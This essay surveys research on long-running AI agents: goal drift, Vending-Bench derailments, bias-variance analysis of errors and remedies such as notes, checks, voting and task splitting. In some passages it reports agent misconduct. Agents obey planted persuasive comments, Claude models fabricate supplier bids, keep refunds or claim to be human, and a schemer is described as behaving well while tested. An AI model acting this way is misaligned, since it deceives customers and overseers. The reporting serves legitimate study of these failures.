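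The rise over twelve tasks can't come from later tasks being harder, because Saebo and colleagues shuffled the task order in every run. But persuasive comments also accumulated over each run, so the rise could come from the longer context, the added persuasion, or both. Most of the runs without such comments showed little or no drift, which suggests that persuasion was the cause. In the exceptions, agents increasingly ignored an instruction to write passwords into the code, but the judge found no sign that they ignored it deliberately.

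It is debatable whether all of this counts as drift. Some of the planted comments posed as notices from a security reviewer or the legal department. A human programmer would probably stop and ask about such a notice, but an agent that obeys it without asking may believe that the company has changed its mind. Testers have no agreed criterion for separating drift from reasonable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

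### Does drift keep growing?

People often assume that drift accumulates, with each turn taking the model a little further from its instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a finite level instead. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a tested model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that stays on its goal. The difference, D, is zero when the two models agree completely. They describe its course with the equation

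D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is the systematic change from one turn to the next, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder of the goal. To estimate g, they fitted a straight line, a + b × D. If b is negative, a large D tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow. The two tendencies cancel at D = −a/b, the equilibrium.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the fit gave a = 29.2 and b = −1.432, so the equilibrium is 29.2/1.432, or about 20.4. If D starts at 10 and there is no noise, the first change is 29.2 − 14.3 = 14.9, which raises D to 24.9. The next change is 29.2 − 35.6 = −6.4, which lowers it to 18.5. D then moves to 21.2 and 20.0, approaching 20.4. If b were zero, nothing would pull the model back, and D would rise by 29.2 every turn, reaching about 127 by the fifth.

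The equation also shows why a reminder has to be repeated. A reminder that lowers D by 5 at every turn reduces the equilibrium from 20.4 to 16.9, but a single reminder of the same strength has almost no effect three turns later. Similarly, in Serval's counter experiment, a correction before every message kept the count right, while a single correction often didn't.

In simulated customer-service conversations where the tested models played the customer, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average drift (D) by 6 to 12% for all three models. An AI judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their goals rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 points out of five. On a writing task with conflicting style requests, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B version from 14.8 to 15.7.

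The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence for an equilibrium. Most of the fitted values of b are close to −1, and when b = −1 the next D doesn't depend on the current one. Readings that scatter randomly around a fixed average would give the same result, so a negative b doesn't demonstrate a force pulling the model back. A constant difference in writing style between a small Llama model and GPT-4.1 could produce such readings. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.444, which makes each swing about 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the equation, taken literally, never settles. The writing runs had only eight turns, too few to fit such a line reliably.

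The remaining finding is that D did not climb steadily over eight to ten turns, even as the requests conflicted more and more with the instructions. That counts against the simplest picture, in which drift accumulates endlessly. But drift can also level off at a bad level, as it did in the payment test, where GPT-5 mini's violations leveled off at 100%.

### Runs of a thousand steps

These experiments last from eight turns to a few dozen steps, apart from the longest trading runs, and nearly all of them introduce a second goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary long work. Agents built 3D browser games from a written description, starting from an empty folder. A typical build took two and a half to eight hours and about a thousand model calls, with several compactions. The models included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both far newer than those in the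 trading tests.

Bai and colleagues cut the log of each build into quarters, sampled up to eight operations from each quarter, and had AI reviewers judge whether each operation still served the task. Over whole runs, 100% of the judged operations served the task for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest games, Kimi K3's rate rose from a low of 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last. Most of its lapses broke rules about how to work, such as writing code when the user had asked only for a plan. Excluding those, its overall rate was 99.3%.

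GPT-6.1 Sol strayed from its original plan late in the largest builds, where the share of operations that followed the plan fell from 100% to 91.4%. Nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and it typically came from additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. A test that scored the agent against its first plan would have counted this work as drift.

This is the best evidence that length alone doesn't make current models abandon a goal, so it weakens premise 2 as far as goals are concerned. But the logs came only from finished builds, which leaves out any agent that wandered off and never delivered a game. The reviewers saw about 8% of operations, so they would usually miss a single serious breach. Two reviewers agreed 92% of the time, but they would often agree by chance because almost every label was "aligned", and the agreement beyond chance was only moderate. Also,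 nobody tried to persuade the agents to build something else.

Agents may lose safety rules more easily than goals, as they did under compaction. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 stopped applying earlier safety constraints to resumed tasks in up to 11.5% of cases.

An agent can also keep its goal but stop before reaching it. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software repositories. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4 often collected 50 items, but at 100 they succeeded in only three of nine attempts under each condition. A drift score would miss this failure because it measures which goal the agent is working toward, not whether the agent reaches it.

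## When long runs fail, do they fail at random?

In the item-collecting test by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, agents with the same model and instructions finished some attempts and stopped short in others. If long runs fail mostly by chance, a second attempt may succeed, but trying again won't help if something lasting in the model or the task makes them fail the same way every time.

### A vending business that sometimes collapses

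*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the best-known example of the same model doing well in one long run and badly in the next. The job is deliberately easy, so that failures would reveal trouble staying on course rather than a lack of skill. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices, while a second agent, standing in for a human helper, fills the machine and collects the cash. A formula sets each day's sales based on prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

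A Vending-Bench run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but that total almost certainly counts the same text many times. At each step the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it has saved and looked up, and about a thousand model calls of nearly that size add up to 25 million tokens. The runs therefore have many steps but a short context by current standards.

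Each model had five runs. The table shows six of the nine models. The two right-hand columns give the average day sales stopped for good and the average day the 30,000 tokens filled up.

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Sales stopped | Context full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | day 86 | day 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | day 35 | day 33 |
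| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | day 8 | day 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | day 25 | day 111 |

A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more on average. In its best run it tracked daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

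### How the runs derailed

Most derailments began with the same mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email giving an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it treated the goods as delivered, though they might not arrive until later in the day, and told the second agent to stock the machine. The second agent reported an error because there was nothing to stock. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the models looked for other explanations.

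In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It still had $476 when the scaffold prompted it to continue, but it answered that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

Other models made the same mistake and reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and then sent the supplier legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to find someone who could fix the delivery and later began typing out descriptions of its tool calls instead of making them, so it could not act for about 1,300 messages. Recovery was rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message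 245, noticed the date on an old email more than 800 messages later, and went back to selling.

These failures were only partly random. Models from three companies misread the delivery date, so the weakness is shared. Runs varied by chance in whether the agent made this mistake and how far it strayed from its task afterwards.

### Was a full context to blame?

Backlund and Petersson argue that filling the context window did not cause the failures, or was not the only cause. Most models kept selling after the context had filled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for another 51 days on average. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 would mean the two were unrelated and 1 that they rose together perfectly.

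That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. This higher correlation doesn't show that a full context causes the collapse. A model that takes many steps per simulated day will both fill its context and reach the 2,000-message limit in fewer days, so the two measures would tend to rise together anyway.

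Backlund and Petersson tested directly whether more memory helps. They gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and it did worse with more, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of failure. The email that models misread had also usually arrived only days before they derailed, which is further evidence against forgetting.

*State drift* is a name for this kind of failure, in which an agent's notes about its situation become wrong while each step of its reasoning still looks sensible. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) compared an agent's notes with the true state of two small text-based tasks. The notes went wrong early and stayed wrong, and letting the agent keep more of its past notes did not fix them. This evidence is thin because the agent ran on a model with only 2 billion parameters, and the paper judged whether the reasoning stayed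 sound partly by its length, which is a poor measure.

### Loops and lost threads

The Vending-Bench agents could never see more than 60,000 tokens of history, so the test could not detect problems that appear only in longer contexts. In 2025 Google reported that a Gemini agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens. This was an observation of one agent, not a controlled experiment, but it fits Arike and colleagues' trading test, in which agents copied their own past behavior.

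Loops also appeared in Vending-Bench without a huge context. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. With no fee to cover, it often waited for the next day, over and over.

Coding agents can also fail after reaching the right part of a codebase. *Coherence Collapse*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, studies these failures by comparing the record of each run with its outcome. This distinguishes agents that never found the relevant code from those that found it and then strayed from a working solution. A test that scores only the final result would count both as failures.

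How runs fail seems to depend on the model. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, published 792 runs of AI models on coding tasks. In nearly 80% of their failures, GPT-5.6 models had found the right files but fixed them incorrectly. Claude Fable 5 had touched the right files in only a quarter of its failures. Each model failed only a handful of times, so the project calls this a hint. A wrong fix in the right file can also come from a lack of skill rather than a loss of coherence. Still, if each model family fails in its own way, its failures are not purely random.

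### Have derailments become rarer?

When long runs fail, they probably do fail at random, though nobody has published a count. Andon Labs now runs a harder version of its test, which covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

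Scores have climbed quickly, though not steadily. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had set a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times the record.

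An average of five runs can't show how many collapsed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. But the agent in these five runs started with only $500, and an average above $11,000 would be hard to reach if runs regularly collapsed.

Andon Labs now reports failures that look much more purposeful. Claude Opus 5 reached its record partly by fabricating supplier bids. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all showed deceptive and power-seeking behavior, and that Fable 5 moves back toward that behavior after the better-behaved Opus 4.8. In these cases the agent stays on its goal for the whole year and breaks rules to reach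 it.

Real shops are messier, and people step in when something goes wrong. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*, the agent hallucinated a deal with a fictional "Sarah" at Andon Labs, responded with suspicion when a real employee pointed this out, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, along with better tools and stricter procedures.

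Strange behavior continued. Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive, and staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts eventually stopped this. Other mistakes were consistent. The chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems stemmed from training the models to be helpful, and such training will tend to make a model give money away on every run.

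An agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has run Andon Market in San Francisco since the spring of 2026. The shop is one of the AI-run stores and cafés that grew within a year out of a vending machine project in Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while an employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It acted only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks staff to remove it (Slashdot, 2026, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*). By September the shop's funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000.

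*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of another Andon Labs agent, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In these accounts, the agents forget and misjudge things but keep working, whereas the 2025 models often stopped. The accounts come from the company that runs the shops and from visiting reporters, so they cover memorable incidents more than ordinary days.

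### Splitting error into bias and variance

To say how random a model's failures are, researchers need a measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, take one from statistics. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

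Error incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means almost all its mistakes are inconsistent. The variation comes from randomness in generating each answer and, on some tests, from changing the examples in the prompt. The model itself stays fixed, whereas in ordinary machine learning the variation comes from training a model several times.

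Suppose two agents each rebuild the invoicing program eight times, and four tests check the tax, discounts, late fees and due dates. Agent A fails the late-fee test every time and passes the rest. Agent B also fails one test per attempt, but the failed test varies, and it fails each test twice overall. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1, both agents have an error of 0.25.

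Agent A's average score on the late-fee test is 0, so its squared bias on that test is 1. Its squared bias on the other three tests is 0, so the average over the four tests is 0.25. Every attempt is identical, so its variance and error incoherence are both 0. Agent B's average score on every test is 0.75, so its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its error incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75. Agent A has misunderstood something about late fees, while agent B makes mistakes at random. Running agent B several times and combining the results would remove most of its errors, but doing the same with agent A would not help.

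On a single pass-or-fail test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is p. It therefore rises as the agent improves. An agent that goes from never passing a test to passing half the time halves its error, but its error incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

### What made errors less consistent

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real software problems. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gives to each option. They measured bias as the distance between the right answer and the model's average probabilities, and variance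 as the average distance between those average probabilities and the probabilities from each attempt.

In every setting, error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error incoherence but about the same accuracy, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because some attempts may run long after they have gone wrong.

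By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they used the extra room to backtrack and correct themselves. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. An agent acting in the world can't easily use this method, because it can't repeat an action such as deleting a customer's emails and average the results.

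The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models answering general-knowledge questions, larger ones made fewer errors at every difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they stayed as scattered or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a second experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey in the same paper, people judged more intelligent animals, organizations and AI models to be less coherent, though opinions about coherence are weak evidence about behavior.

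Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

### The dispute over what it means

Critics first objected to the term "incoherence". In everyday use, an incoherent agent can't follow a consistent plan, but error incoherence measures only how much of a model's error comes from variance rather than bias, however small the total error is. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would hardly ever be wrong but would have an error incoherence of almost 1. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. A good poker player also varies its play on purpose, so treating all variation as noise could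 lead to misjudging skilled play.

One of the paper's authors accepted much of this and suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency". The author distinguished three things people call coherence: how few errors a model makes, whether its errors agree across separate attempts, and whether errors within a single run are related. The paper measured the second, but a long plan depends mostly on the first and third.

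The bias term also mixes failures with different causes. A model may give the same wrong answer every time because it doesn't know the right one, because it has picked up a goal its developers never trained it to have, or because they trained it toward a badly chosen goal. Hägele and colleagues describe the last two as separate parts of bias but did not measure them separately. Critics pointed out that the small models in the optimizer experiment were biased because they were weak. A drop in that bias as models grow provides little evidence about whether a capable model would have the wrong goal.

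Some critics also thought the main result was nearly automatic, because harder tasks produce more slips without making a model more likely to pursue a hidden goal. The share of failures that were slips was therefore bound to rise. The experiments also did not include a model known to be hiding a wrong goal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the "hot mess" idea in 2023 and co-wrote the paper, replied. He conceded that the team had written the blog post hastily and revised it to say that the measure concerns only the makeup of errors. He also agreed that the link with model size is complicated, but called the link with length extremely robust. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but make no comparable effort to change how it splits into bias and variance. The open question is what the remaining failures will look like. He said a schemer that consistently steered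 toward its own outcome would show up as bias, and where variance dominates, a wrong goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of a model or over time. He made an exception for goals that developers had directly trained into a model by mistake. He also trusted measured trends more than thought experiments to predict future systems.

His answer about schemers holds only if the schemer misbehaves during the test. A model that behaves well while researchers are measuring it adds nothing to the bias, and its few genuine mistakes would make it look incompetent but harmless. The critics are right that the paper can't settle whether a capable AI would scheme. But when they claim that the main result is automatic, they overlook the comparison of attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were less consistent even though the difficulty was constant.

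### Long reasoning or long runs?

Most of the evidence is about long reasoning, where a model thinks about one question and gives one answer. SWE-bench is the only real agent task, and the models date from mid-2025. None of the experiments tested what happens after many compactions or over days of work. The optimizer experiment follows a run step by step, and error incoherence rose with each step, but its models only imitated a mathematical procedure.

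METR's data on longer tasks suggest the opposite. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on about another third. The consistent successes add no error, and the consistent failures add only bias. Even if GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every remaining task, random variation between runs would account for no more than about a fifth of its total error. Most of its failures were therefore consistent, because some tasks were beyond its ability rather than because it had the wrong goals.

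METR scores whole tasks and Hägele and colleagues score individual software tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. An agent can fail a task every time while breaking different tests on each attempt. Together, the results suggest that a model may be unable to complete a long task for stable reasons, even when the way it fails varies.

Variation between runs is also weak evidence of how consistently an agent behaves within a run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's FBI run was an outlier compared with its profitable ones, but the model behaved consistently within it. It kept treating the business as closed for hundreds of messages, despite repeated prompts to continue. An agent can fail by holding firmly to a mistaken idea, and repeating the run will show only that it doesn't do so every time.

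## How do builders keep an agent on course past one context window?

Builders use four main remedies, each for a different failure. External memory, such as files or a database outside the context, lets an agent recover what a summary dropped. Checks catch a mistake before later steps build on it. Splitting a task among fresh contexts keeps old text from crowding out what the agent currently needs. Training on long runs teaches a model to write summaries it can continue from. Most long projects combine several remedies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

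### Notes and records outside the context

In the invoicing job, the agent could keep a file listing the rule about customer records, the finished features and the remaining ones, and read it after every compaction. Pinning constraints to each summary does the same on a smaller scale, but the scaffold adds the constraints to the agent's context automatically. An agent that has to remember to read its notes may not do it, as when Luna, the shop agent, lost track of its own attendance policy.

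Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, avoids this. Its agents write and edit a shared folder called the Field Guide, and the scaffold puts the folder's index into every agent's context at the start. The only rule is a line limit. Lin thinks the most useful entries record surprises, because a model's training doesn't change during a project and the next agent would otherwise be surprised by the same thing.

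Choosing what to write down is hard because the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic says of its own work on agent memory. Summaries have the same problem, but a file has far more room, so the agent can keep more and look it up later.

The notes a model writes can also be wrong. Ordinary software can keep a more trustworthy record of what the agent has done. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* recommends that the software running the agent save the result of every step that touches the outside world. If the process crashes two weeks into a stock order, the program restarts, skips the recorded steps and rebuilds its state from the record, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether it placed the order. But the article warns that "durable is not the same as correct". The record preserves bad decisions as well as good ones, and a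 supplier can raise its price while the agent waits.

*From Memory to Guide* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex agent with and without a component that turns stored coding know-how into guidance during the run. On four tasks where runs averaged eight and a half hours, the share of confirmed passes rose from 29.9% to 37.1% with the component, and the coding agent used about a third fewer tokens. The gain was modest, and most requirements remained unmet either way.

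### Catching errors before they spread

Checks let an agent repair more of its errors, and so work for longer with the same chance of success. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a test catches nine in ten of the wrong steps, which the agent then redoes. Of 10,000 first attempts, 9,900 are right, 90 are wrong and caught, and 10 are wrong and missed. After the agent redoes the 90, about 10 steps are still wrong. The error rate has dropped from 1% to about 0.1%, so the agent can manage a task about ten times as long. The agent takes about 1% more steps and also has to run the test.

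A second test that catches nine in ten of the errors the first one missed would cut the error rate to 0.01% and make the manageable task another ten times longer. This works only if the two tests miss different errors. When the invoicing agent misread "04/05", its own tests passed because they contained the same mistake, and ten more tests from the same agent might have passed too. Comparing late fees with the old program's output would have exposed the error.

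Cursor therefore varies what its reviewers can see. Some review agents get the full record of the worker's run, some only its output, and some only the codebase. Some run on a different model. Lin reports that no single reviewer caught everything, but that reviewers with different blind spots caught more together. Lin suspects that these reviewers did much to sustain the quality of Cursor's long runs, but has not tested their effect separately.

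### Voting through a million steps

Builders can also reduce errors without any test by asking for the same step several times and taking the answer that wins the vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure. Reasoning models working alone had been reliable only up to five or six disks, or 63 moves at most.

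For each move, the system keeps asking for answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is P^s. The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy of each answer | One answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
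|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | effectively zero | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | effectively zero | effectively zero | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero | 98% |

At 99.9% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote lets an agent handle tasks about a thousand times longer. The number of answers needed rises slowly, because a lead of 3 usually takes only three answers.

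Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and a lead of 3. Each call included only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so the model had no long history to lose track of and no earlier mistakes to imitate. It returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because long answers were wrong about one time in ten and short ones about one time in a thousand. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

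### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea is much older than language models. John von Neumann's lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) discuss how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. One of his examples is a memory cell that may flip its stored value on any cycle. If the chance of a flip is 1%, the cell has only a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles, and about a 50% chance after 1,000, which is no better than guessing.

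Von Neumann's first solution was to run three copies of the machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that takes the vote fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies each err 1% of the time, a majority vote by a perfect voter cuts the error to 0.03%. If the voter errs 0.1% of the time, the total error is 0.13%, and about three-quarters of it comes from the voter. A system can never be more reliable than its last part, which here is the voter. If the voter fails one time in six or more, repeated voting makes the output less reliable, until it approaches random. For a general network built this way, von Neumann needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time.

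When unreliable parts vote on a result, the parts that count the votes are unreliable too. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" problem. Von Neumann's second scheme carried each signal on a bundle of wires instead of one. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, it could reach a failure rate of 10^−20 by using 60,000 times as many parts.

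Meyerson and colleagues need far less redundancy than von Neumann did because an ordinary program counts their votes. Such programs almost never miscount, so the system can pass one agreed answer to the next step. Von Neumann could not trust any single result, so his first scheme roughly tripled the number of parts for each stage added to the longest chain. When a language model judges another model's work, as in most coding projects, the checker can again make mistakes.

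### What voting needs

Each vote has to cover only a few steps. If an agent is 99% accurate per step and each vote covers 1,000 steps, the agent produces a fully correct answer about once in 23,000 attempts, so two correct answers will almost never appear in the same vote. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each vote.

The errors also have to be independent, or at least different. If an answer is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, requiring a lead of 3 lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%. Even in the Hanoi puzzle, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If errors had been independent, one or two steps in the million should have had two wrong answers in the first two votes. There were many more when the system kept long or badly formatted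 answers, and discarding those answers removed some of the excess. Errors on real tasks look even less independent. GPT-5 failed about a third of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt, and models from three companies made the same mistake about delivery dates in Vending-Bench. More votes would not have helped much in either case.

Finally, the system needs some way to recognize a right answer. Voting treats agreement as a sign of correctness, and agreement is easy to check when each answer is a disk and a peg. Two good designs for an invoice page will almost never match exactly. The Hanoi agents also had the strategy in their prompts, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work, along with finding out which important problems are hard to divide into small steps.

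### Splitting a task among fresh contexts

A less extreme way to split a task is to give each agent a piece it can finish within one context. In Cursor's system, planner agents divide the goal into pieces and worker agents carry them out. According to Lin, single agents drift because they have to hold the whole plan and the current detail in the same context, so they neglect one or the other. Planners never write code, so their contexts don't fill up with it.

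Splitting the work among agents replaces one agent's loss of coherence with a risk that the agents will understand the project differently. Two planners may build the same feature in different ways, or undo each other's changes to the same file. Cursor had its agents record design decisions in shared documents that the code referred to. A separate agent resolved contradictions, and another settled conflicting edits for both sides.

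To test its old and new systems, Cursor had each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no source code, tests or internet access, and did not know that Cursor would grade the result on millions of queries with known answers. With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system made 68,000 changes in two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts. It also built three separate packages for the same query language. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Across the four combinations of models Cursor tried, the new system scored 73% to 85% after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. The new system eventually passed every query with all four combinations.

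The models and time limits were the same, so the comparison shows that coordination matters. It doesn't show that a team stays on course better than a single agent, because Cursor graded its solo runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 too informally for Lin to draw conclusions. Splitting the work did not always keep agents on course either. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol but replaced it with GPT-5.5 because Sol went into "runaway spirals" unlike anything the other models produced.

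A single agent can also split up its own work. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let an agent branch off to handle a subtask, then fold the branch away, keeping only a short summary of the outcome. A search through 40 files might become one line naming the right file. The agent did at least as well as an ordinary agent on research and software tasks, with a working context a tenth the size, and it clearly beat agents that summarized their whole context. Folding happens at the end of a subtask, when most of the detail is no longer needed.

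### Training a model on its own summaries

Sun and colleagues had to train their model to fold well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. In such training, each attempt usually ends at the end of one context window, so the model gets no practice at resuming from a summary.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trains its coding model to keep working past one context window. When the context fills during a practice task, the model writes a summary and continues from it, several times if the task is hard. Cursor then scores the finished code and applies that score to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary dropped a fact the model needed, the code usually comes out worse, and training makes similar summaries less likely. Cursor reports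 that this method consistently produced fewer errors than asking for a summary with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. Cursor also penalizes the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

Training an agent to write summaries is harder than training its other actions, because a summary determines what the agent sees afterwards. When the model's summaries change during training, the situations it learns from change too. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that treating summaries as ordinary actions makes training unstable. Their method scores summaries and actions separately, and adds a penalty that keeps the agent's behaviour after a summary close to what it would have been with the full history. *SWE-MeM* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to compress, under conditions that resemble the list Li and colleagues showed their models.

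A model learns to preserve only what the reward depends on. Cursor rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. If a summary omits the rule about customer records and the agent edits one, the invoices may still come out right, and the summary would then still earn a high score. This training should therefore help an agent keep track of its work more than obey limits, unless the developer also checks for broken rules. That matches the compaction studies, where summaries kept the goal but lost the prohibitions.

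### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest test of these remedies so far comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading an effort to do this with five years of funding.

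Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude's first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and did the same work twice.

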